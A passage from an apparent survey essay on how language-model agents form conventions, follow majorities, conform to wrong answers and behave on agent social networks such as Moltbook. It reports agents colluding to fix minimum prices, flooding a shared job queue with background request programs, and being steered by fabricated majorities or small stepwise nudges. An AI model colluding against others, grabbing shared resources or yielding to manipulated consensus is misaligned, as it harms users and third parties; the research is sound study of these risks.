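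This design prevents a model's word preferences from determining which words enter the game. Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the deletion rule still applies, because the code here does delete the alternatives. The question to the listener was also odd, since a listener asked whether to add a word already on the list could reasonably answer "no". De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could change the rates, but they did not test this.

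Several of these studies date from 2026, but their models are mostly older or much smaller than that year's leading models. Bin Tareaf says his results don't establish how frontier models behave. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places committed minorities in networks among the best-connected agents, among the least connected, or at random. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures critical masses for colours, shapes, letters and emotions in populations of up to 10,000 Qwen and Phi agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) includes a somewhat newer model, GPT-5 mini, and finds that the pull of the majority stays about the same or grows slightly in larger groups.

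More capable models might play the naming game differently. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked about the number of players, the most capable models they tested added that the best strategy would change in a whole population. A model that can reason before each choice might infer from its record that its partners were changing, as some human participants did. Bin Tareaf tested only one model trained to reason at length. Its agents agreed just as quickly after he shuffled the names, although they settled on E instead of A. One small model is not enough to show that reasoning made the difference.

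The game also leaves out most of what agents do when they communicate. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners described abstract figures to each other, a task in which people's descriptions usually become shorter and more stable with practice. Pairs of people formed conventions, as did pairs of language models, but mixed pairs did not.

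## Language model agents follow majorities and act alike, 2024 to 2026

In a naming game, an agent learns one partner's choice at a time. Many platforms instead show how many others have chosen each option, so an agent can pick the most popular one. Agents that run on the same model may also agree without copying anyone, because they respond similarly to the same situation.

Researchers can test this regularity, like any other, by checking whether agents still agree when they can't see one another's choices or when the other option has an early lead.

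### The pull of the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied whether agents copy each other when they have almost no other basis for choosing. Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with another, such as the letters "k" and "z". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The prompt called the other agents "friends" but included no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. The agents had no memory, and the list left out their own previous choice. The program repeatedly swapped the two names at random to cancel out any preference for one letter.

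The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They measured the majority by *m*, the difference between the two camps as a share of the group. An even split gives *m* = 0, a 60–40 split in favour of the first option gives 0.2, and full agreement on it gives 1. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, an agent's chance of choosing the first option roughly followed the curve

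P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, determines how steep the curve is. The formula gives these chances of choosing the first option:

| Share of the group already holding the option | *β* = 0 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
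| 100% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

A lasting majority can form only if *β* is above 1, where a small lead tends to grow. At or below 1, an agent's probability of choosing the leading option is lower than that option's current share, so any lead tends to shrink.

More capable models generally had steeper curves. In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo agents tended to go against small majorities. For most models, *β* fell once groups became large enough. Miscounting probably doesn't explain the drop, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks regardless of the list's length.

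### The critical group size

Even when everyone agrees, an agent may still pick the other option on its next turn. With *β* = 2, the chance is about 2%. A group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time on average, so it is often unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 21, so it is practically never unanimous.

For the average number of dissenters to stay below about one, *β* has to exceed half the natural logarithm of the group size *N*:

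*β* > ½ ln *N*

This requires a *β* of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required *β* rises with group size, while the actual *β* falls for most models, and the two meet at the critical group size. The time a group needs to agree grows with the logarithm of *N* below that size and exponentially above it.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above 3.5 in groups of 1,000, the largest they tested, so its limit is unknown. They timed GPT-4 Turbo only once in a group of 1,000. The limits probably vary with the choice agents face, as the effects of group size did in the naming game.

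Consensus here means unanimity, so a group of 1,000 agents with *β* = 2 counts as failing to reach it, although about 98% of its members hold the same option at any moment. For most practical purposes, that would be a well-established convention. Majorities disappear only when *β* falls to 1 or below.

In another demonstration, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents, and a program split the group by opinion whenever the agents failed to agree. The program kept splitting the resulting groups until they were small enough to be stable. This illustrates the critical size well, but no agent chose to leave a group.

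*Science Advances* published the final version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, in 2026, and press reports followed in August. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release, compared the result with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, because maintaining 150 relationships is very different from choosing between two letters while seeing everyone else's choice. De Marzo was more cautious in Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, saying that the study identified only a basic ingredient of cooperation and did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks.

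### When the majority is wrong

Following the majority does no harm when both options are equally good. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested what people do when the majority is plainly wrong. Participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

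*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted the experiment for twelve open models that can process images. The main task was to say which of two coloured squares matched a third. The researchers used only images that the model always got right on its own. They then told it that other "participants" had already answered, and listed up to ten invented wrong answers. Every model became more likely to answer wrongly, and some almost always did. In a few of the larger models, the effect levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as it does in people.

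One possible explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns, so a model that has just read "B" ten times may write "B" again. Bellina and colleagues found that the effect shrank markedly when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and nearly vanished when half were. They take this as evidence that the models respond to disagreement. But correct answers also interrupt the repetition, so the result fits both explanations.

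Changing the description of the participants is a better test, because the repetition stays the same and so can't explain any differences. Models conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". They also conformed more to members of their own group, even when the group was just an arbitrary letter, and most models conformed more when told that others would see their reply. The weak effect of "chatbots" suggests that experiments with unnamed participants may overstate how much agents copy peers they know to be AI systems.

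Models conformed more on harder images, but their confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference. By contrast, *Conformity in Large Language Models* found that models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answers. The two studies used different tasks, so uncertainty may matter only for some kinds of question.

Bellina and colleagues tested models with at most 34 billion parameters and required an immediate one-letter answer. Newer models also conform, but less indiscriminately. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shifted strongly towards answers close to their own, but hardly at all towards distant ones. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. The paper therefore suggests that a few agents could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. This is an inference from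 single steps, and over a whole series a model might notice how far it had drifted.

### Opinions that a group cannot easily leave

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* used almost the same game as De Marzo and colleagues, but replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opinions. Models usually have a preference between opinions, so the formula gains a second number, *h*, for this bias:

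P(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

A positive *h* favours the first opinion. If *h* is 0.2, the bias cancels a 60% majority for the second opinion, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. A larger majority can outweigh the bias and keep the group on the opinion that its members would otherwise reject.

Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups ended up on each side. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with it. The bias towards "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" was strong enough that every group moved to renewable energy from any starting point.

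A group can get stuck in this way if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

For *β* = 2 the limit is 0.27, so a bias that a 63% majority would cancel out is just about strong enough to prevent it. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. For most pairs, it correctly predicted whether the group would stay there or recover.

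Temporary pressure can permanently change such a group's opinion. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, then removed them. The 50 ordinary agents kept the new opinion, although none of them remembered the added agents. The opinion had become a convention in the sense that each agent saw a majority whenever it had to choose, and preserved that majority by choosing the same way. In the energy example, even 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

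Agents respond to the majority they see, which may not be the real one. A minority could therefore have the same effect as a larger group if it posted more often or if a ranking rule favoured it.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, described the finding as agents adopting "unsafe values", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what its agents would choose if opinions started evenly split. This applies even when the choice is harmless, and the opinion pairs include cats and dogs. The agents saw no arguments and only had to name an opinion, so a model that changed its stated opinion might still refuse to act on it.

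### The same model in the same situation

Agents may also agree when they have had little or no chance to copy one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a clear example. In August 2026, the company described experiments in which groups of Claude agents built a computer game together. In an early version, all the agents started at once, and 18 out of 30 created a branch with the name "mvp-game-loop". (A branch is a separate line of work in a shared code repository.)

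This can happen without any interaction. If a single agent in that situation chooses the name 60% of the time, 30 agents that have never interacted will produce about 18 branches with the same name. In the terms used earlier, this is a regularity, not evidence of a naming convention, let alone a norm.

Anthropic reports other cases:

- Multiple agents in a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on subject matter.
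- Over half the agents in another group, asked to create something impressive, built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a self-hosting compiler (one that can compile its own code). They could talk to one another but still chose similar projects and ran into similar failures.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

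Acting alike does the most damage when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The strategy might have worked for a single agent, but it jammed the system when all the agents used it.

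The effects of sameness and communication are harder to separate in Anthropic's pricing game. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

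The agreed minimum prices come closer to a norm than the branch names do, because agents proposed a rule to one another and could expect others to follow it. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone punished a seller for undercutting. Prices that matched to the penny are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit deal, since sellers of identical goods may also reach the same price through competition. How far the price stayed above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic gives no figure for this.

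These are selected examples from one company's models, and the job-queue figures come from one run. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, designed an experiment to separate how similarly agents act to begin with from how much they adjust that similarity when rewarded for matching or differing. Language models acted very similarly from the start. Like people, they also adjusted to incentives, so their agreement was not entirely fixed. They did extremely well when rewarded for matching, but were worse than people at staying different when rewarded for that.

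### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups often need one member to speak up against the rest. Anthropic tested whether models do this by having groups of four copies of a model choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual members also knew facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

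Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give it at least three of the four votes 31% of the time, so discussion helped little or not at all in most of these groups. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the information was sufficient.

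Agents' tendencies to copy each other and to reason alike can reinforce each other. Agents that reason alike from the same shared facts are likely to start with the same wrong answer. An agent with a decisive fact then faces what looks like a consensus among three others. Anthropic notes a similar problem in human groups, where people often fail to mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others agree.

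Making agents more sceptical isn't an obvious solution. In another Anthropic test, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Agents did better if they noticed the contradictions and discounted the liar. But in the voting test, distrusting the one member that disagrees would make the problem worse. People rely partly on courts, reputations and peer review. Anthropic points out that these change the incentives around communication, so that too much or too little trust gets caught and corrected, without making anyone a better judge of truth.

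### How much agreement proves

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effective number of votes when any two of *N* votes have a correlation of *ρ*:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

When the correlation between votes, *ρ*, is 0.5, a thousand votes are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Adding voters can never raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/*ρ*.

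Using different models helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models judging other models' output was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Under the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.39, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also make more similar errors.

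*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Voting may still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

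Agreement is also better evidence when a problem has many possible wrong answers, because copies that make random slips will scatter among them, while those that reason correctly will reach the same answer. Agreement on the result of a long calculation is therefore better evidence than agreement on one of two options. Letting the agents talk before they vote can help if one can show the others a step they can check, but it can also lead them to copy one another.

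### When it helps to be alike

The same tendencies make coordination easy. Schelling's subjects could meet in New York without an agreement because one place stood out to most of them. Copies of a model are likely to find the same option obvious, so they can often choose the same file name or message format without communicating. Two of Anthropic's 30 agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same branch name. This was a nuisance because each agent needed its own branch, but it would have been useful if they had needed to find one another's work.

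When agents start out divided, following the majority can then bring them to agreement. De Marzo and colleagues note that conventions formed this way would make agents more predictable to one another when no option is better than the rest. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on common practices might prevent failures such as the flooded job queue.

Contact can also help copies become less alike. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, with only 12 in common. But the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the core code that the separate agents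 were limited to. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar amount of text per flaw.

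## Moltbook and other social networks of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Laboratory experiments give agents a narrow task and a short time to do it. Since 2023, people have also built social networks on which AI agents post, follow each other and vote for weeks or months, with few limits on what they discuss. These networks can reveal patterns that don't appear in short experiments, but researchers often can't tell whether an agent or its owner decided what to post.

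### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023. It resembles X (formerly Twitter), except that every account belongs to a language model agent. A person writes a short description of the agent's personality and watches what it does. The platform repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action, such as posting, searching, liking a post or following another agent. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reported that the platform had more than 45,000 accounts and that they ran on ChatGPT.

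In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents over about a year. They first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form connections. They compared agents by using software to turn each agent's posts into a list of numbers representing their average meaning. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents than random ones.

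The study then looked for social influence by checking whether connected agents became more alike. The similarity between connected agents' posts rose about sixfold in a year. It also rose among the 4,805 agents whose owners had given them no description, so the descriptions can't explain the rise. The posts of agents with descriptions came to resemble those descriptions less.

Hashemi and Macy describe this as consistent with influence, but connected agents could also become more alike without affecting each other. For example, they might all respond to the same trending topic, or the platform might switch them to a new model.

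Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) examined some of these possibilities in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. They had GPT-4o-mini score the language of about 20,000 agents every week, from 0 (masculine-coded) to 100 (feminine-coded). Their model predicts the change in an agent's score from the previous week's scores, using the agent's own score and the average score of the agents it followed. It also accounts for each agent's usual level and for anything that shifted all agents' scores in a given week. They found evidence that agents both chose to follow others with similar scores and moved towards the scores of those they followed.

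A shared event that affected only one part of the network could still look like influence in this model. Fadaei and colleagues therefore also used a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of the followed accounts from the tendency of similar agents to connect. Withholding some posts from randomly chosen followers would be a better test, but only the platform's operator could do that.

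### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts up or down. People are only supposed to watch.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes how they took part. The owner's computer holds one file that describes the agent's personality and another, supplied by Moltbook, that explains how to use the site. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent at regular intervals of four hours or more. The agent then reads some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time.

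Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents by 2 February and 2.6 million by 12 February. These totals are a poor measure of activity, because one person could register any number of agents with a simple program. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. It also found that about 17,000 people were behind the first 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. The flaw also let anyone post as any agent. The site went offline on 31 January for about two days, and when the site returned, every agent needed new login credentials.

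Most accounts were active only briefly. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that 46% of the accounts they observed posted or commented exactly once. The median time between an account's first and last recorded action was two and a half minutes. Daily posting rose steeply in the first week and then fluctuated at a lower but still high level.

### Unequal votes

Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from Moltbook's first 12 days. Upvotes were far more unequal than posting:

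| What each account did or received | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Posts written | 0.601 |
| Comments written | 0.926 |
| Upvotes received | 0.992 |

The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The median was 9 upvotes and the mean was 441. Among the remaining 99% of accounts, the Gini coefficient was still 0.786.

Active accounts did not necessarily attract attention. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how much they commented on popular accounts' posts, and separately by how many comments they received from those active commenters. No account was in the top 20 of both rankings.

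Accounts that started posting early received far more upvotes. When the accounts that posted are divided into four equal groups by the date of their first post, the earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account, and the later groups averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. These figures don't correct for how long each account had to collect votes. If votes arrived at a steady rate, an account that joined on the first day would have about 12 times as many as one that joined a day before the end of the period studied. Time alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the earliest group's average was 884 times the latest group's, although it could explain much of the gap between their medians, which were 21 and 1.

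Preferential attachment is one possible reason for the rest of the gap. But early accounts may also have had more skilled owners or faced less competition, or the platform may have promoted them. Price and colleagues don't claim to know which mattered most.

The data Price and colleagues used also have large gaps. Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, and it may have missed posts during busy periods. Price and colleagues had only about 7% as many posts as *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which collected 290,251 for the same dates. The small sample probably does not explain the inequality, though, because a separate analysis of nearly 100,000 posts by Tunguz, cited by Ning Li, found a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes.

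More seriously, nobody outside Moltbook can see who voted. One post had 886,840 upvotes, but Li, Li and Zhou found fewer than 60,000 accounts that had ever posted or commented. If each account could vote only once, more than 90% of those upvotes came from accounts that had written nothing. If accounts could vote repeatedly, the total is even harder to interpret. Upvotes on Moltbook may therefore reflect who controlled large numbers of idle accounts more than what active agents read.

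### Whether any account stayed on top

Li, Li and Zhou asked whether the same accounts remained prominent from day to day. For each day, they built a network of who had commented on or replied to whom, and ranked accounts by PageRank, which gives an account a higher score if it receives comments from accounts with high scores.

The ten highest-ranked accounts held a large share of the total score in the first few days, but that share then dropped sharply and stayed low. Li, Li and Zhou also looked for "supernodes", accounts whose scores were well above the rest. They never found more than nine on any day, and the set of accounts changed over time. They concluded that Moltbook had not developed lasting leaders.

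This doesn't contradict the extreme inequality in upvotes, because a Gini coefficient for the whole period barely depends on whether the winners change. Suppose 10,000 accounts compete for votes over 12 days. If one account wins every vote, the Gini coefficient of the totals is 0.9999. If a different account wins all the votes each day, it is 0.9988. Both figures suggest a near-monopoly, but in the second case nobody stays on top for more than a day. The effective number of sources distinguishes the two cases better, since it rises from 1 to 12.

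The two studies also counted different things, upvotes in one and comments in the other. A vote takes almost no effort and could come from an idle account, while a comment requires an agent to write something. The most commented-on account in Li, Li and Zhou's data, eudaemon_0, received 4,462 comments, about 0.2% of the total, so comments were spread much more widely across accounts than upvotes were.

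The evidence against lasting leaders also has limits. The account eudaemon_0 also had the highest PageRank in two other Moltbook datasets, so at least one account did well over the whole period. The rule for identifying supernodes sets the cut-off at the largest gap between neighbouring scores in the ranking, so a small change in scores can change which accounts qualify. Twelve days, interrupted by an outage, is also a short time to establish a reputation.

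Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts. The researchers took this as a sign that agents had no shared view of who mattered. But few agents may have seen the questions, since only a third of them received comments, compared with 81% of the posts in the researchers' main dataset.

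### Comments that changed little

Li, Li and Zhou also tested in two ways whether votes and comments influenced what agents wrote, again by comparing the meaning of posts.

First, they checked whether agents wrote more of what had been popular. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. In each block, they identified the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, then measured whether the next block was closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. On average it wasn't, and the results looked almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random.

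Second, they compared the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on a post, for example the 20 before and the 20 after. The later posts were no closer in meaning than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on. Comparing sequences of words instead of meaning gave similar results in both tests.

These results are good evidence that votes and comments had no large, general effect on what agents wrote about, but they don't rule out narrower effects. An agent could adopt a phrase or a piece of advice from another without changing its usual topics. Also, an agent that never looked up its own scores could not have responded to them.

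Chirper.ai agents did seem to become more like the accounts they followed, but researchers observed them for a year, and in that time a follower may see many posts by the same account. The Moltbook test looked for the effect of a single post within days. The difference between the two platforms may therefore be partly due to differences between the tests.

Some practices did spread quickly on Moltbook. Agents published thousands of nearly identical posts containing commands to create, or "mint", units of cryptocurrency. Li, Li and Zhou point out that coordination can arise rapidly when there is an incentive for it. But the agents' owners had the same incentive, and could have told their agents to publish the commands.

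### Two figures for reciprocity

Researchers also disagree about how often agents returned each other's attention. Price and colleagues put reciprocity, the share of ties matched by a tie in the opposite direction, at about 1%, while *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.9%. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a tie.

| Study | A has a tie to B if | Ties | Reciprocity |
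|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | A comments on B's post | 109,032 | 1.0% |
| Ning Li | A comments on B's post | 68,207 | 1.1% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | A comments on B's post or replies to B's comment | 209,504 | 12.9% |

If agent A comments on agent B's post and B replies underneath, Li, Ma and colleagues count a tie in each direction. Under the narrower definition, B's reply doesn't count, and the tie becomes mutual only if B also comments on one of A's own posts. Ning Li used the narrower definition with different data and got almost the same result as Price and colleagues, which suggests that the definition matters more than the sample.

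But the definition may not explain the whole gap. A reciprocity of 12.9% means about 13,500 mutual pairs, whereas comments alone would produce only about 1,000 if 1% of ties were mutual. To make up the difference, nearly two-thirds of the 19,580 replies in Li, Ma and colleagues' data would each have had to complete a different pair. Their data also included posts with thousands of comments, while Price and colleagues had at most 100 comments per post and so missed some mutual ties. No study has tested how much each difference contributes to the gap.

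Ning Li compares the 1.1% figure with 20% to 30% in typical human social networks and calls the difference 23-fold. Under the broader definition, the difference would be only about twofold. Sustained exchanges still appear to have been uncommon under either definition. Li, Ma and colleagues counted only four replies to comments for every hundred comments on posts.

### How much people directed

Moltbook became famous because agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, invent secret languages and declare hostility to humanity. Ning Li examined when accounts posted to try to find out whether people were behind this.

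An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person may post at any time. Ning Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.44. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

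Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Another 46,094 accounts, or 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

An agent can easily fail this test without any human involvement. Suppose it wakes every four hours and has the same chance *p* of posting each time. Its coefficient of variation is then √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than 75% of the times it wakes. The outage could also distort the result. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours among 20 normal intervals, has a coefficient of about 1.44, so it counts as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out that gap.

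Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. The typical account in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that runs every four hours and posts once each time can post only six times a day. Some of these accounts may have been ordinary programs publishing text on a timer.

Ning Li's main evidence for the method comes from the period after the outage, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This could be because attentive owners, who also prompt their agents more, noticed the problem sooner. But the paper also contains the opposite account, that agents with regular timing resumed posting before people returned.

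The dates are inconsistent too. The paper places the outage between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours, but repeatedly gives its length as 44 hours. A restart on 2 February would fit the stated length and explain why Price and colleagues and Li, Li and Zhou recorded heavy activity that day. If the site did return then, some of the paper's pre-outage figures include posts from after the outage.

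### Where the viral stories came from

To trace the viral content, Ning Li searched for the first post on each of six themes, classified the account that posted it, and measured how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of first account | Fall in prevalence after the outage | Ning Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
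| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| References to "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Ning Li attributed four of the six themes to people and none to a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" appears in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent, which suggested posting about "something you helped your human with today". When many agents use this phrase, the regularity comes from their shared instructions.

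The paper usefully shows that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but its evidence doesn't justify calling the viral content "overwhelmingly human-driven". An account's irregular timing doesn't show that a person wrote any particular post. All six themes became less common after the outage, perhaps because the novelty wore off. Even the theme that Ning Li traced to the platform's instructions declined, so a decline is poor evidence of human origin.

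A person could also start a theme that agents then spread. The search found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and knowing who wrote the first one wouldn't explain the others. But on average, 91% of the content on these themes appeared in new posts and 9% in replies. This suggests that the themes did not spread mainly through conversation, although an agent could also read a post and then write its own on the same theme.

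Evidence of human direction is much stronger for some of the comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's initial data, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Ning Li concludes that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, probably with a single operator. They make any measure based on comments harder to interpret, because comments from one person's program can look like the behaviour of a whole community.

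### How agents found one another

Ning Li estimated that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through the feed and 0.8% through direct mentions. This suggests that agents mostly responded to what the site showed them and rarely sought out a particular account. If so, whoever ranked the feed had considerable power over which agents met.

The public data don't record how an agent found a post, so Ning Li assumed that an agent had found it through the feed of new posts if the post had fewer than ten upvotes when the agent commented. The four accounts with coordinated timing may have inflated the resulting estimate of 85.9%, because 97% to 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for ordinary commenting. The feed may still have been the most common route, but the method doesn't support such a precise estimate.

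Moltbook's instructions also affected what agents posted. About 2.5% of posts followed one of the topics the instructions suggested, and these posts received an average of 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts. Agents may have preferred these posts because they had all read the same suggestions, or the posts may just have been better than the advertisements that filled much of the site.

### Rules and penalties

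There is limited evidence that Moltbook's agents enforced norms. They seldom used downvotes, the simplest penalty available to them. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 3,415,904 upvotes and 11,197 downvotes, or about 305 to 1. Tests by Li, Li and Zhou also suggest that agents whose posts scored badly did not write differently afterwards.

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that agents policed membership of their community. New agents often described themselves as having "hatched" and used lobster emojis, which the researchers interpret as signals of belonging. These greetings could be a convention, or agents could have picked them up from the site's name and theme. To show that the greetings were a norm, the researchers would need evidence of how other agents treated newcomers that left them out.

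Replies that warn against dangerous advice would be better evidence. Manik and Wang studied risky instructions and norm enforcement on Moltbook in 2026. They found that 18.4% of posts contained language urging readers to take some action, according to Li, Ma and colleagues. That figure covers posts that other agents might have objected to, but it doesn't measure how often they did. Even warnings would be weak evidence of a norm between agents, because developers train language models to warn people about unsafe instructions.

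### What survives these doubts

The unequal distribution of votes on Moltbook is well established. Tunguz reports a similar Gini coefficient, and Li, Ma and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. The lack of conversation is also well supported. Ning Li cites work by Lin and colleagues in which more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates. These findings are about accounts, so they don't depend on whether people or agents were behind the posts.

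Price and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned from human writing to defer to popular accounts, that visible vote counts and trending lists may have amplified early leads, and that models trained to be agreeable may seldom challenge high-status accounts. But owners who promoted their own agents, or voted with thousands of idle accounts, could have produced much the same inequality, so explaining it depends on how much owners intervened.

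Ning Li describes low reciprocity and discovery through the feed as features of autonomous agents, but the figures for both come from a network of 22,620 accounts, more than twice the number with enough posts to classify by timing. Recalculating the figures for the 1,510 accounts with regular timing would be a start, although people chose the personalities and instructions of those agents too.

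## Simulated towns with laws and lasting records, 2026

In 2026, two companies published experiments with simulated worlds in which agents have more at stake than on Moltbook, where an agent lost nothing by ignoring the others and most comments got no reply. Agents in these worlds need energy to survive, can help or rob one another, and can leave writing for others to find later. In one world, they can also pass laws.

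### How TerraLingua works

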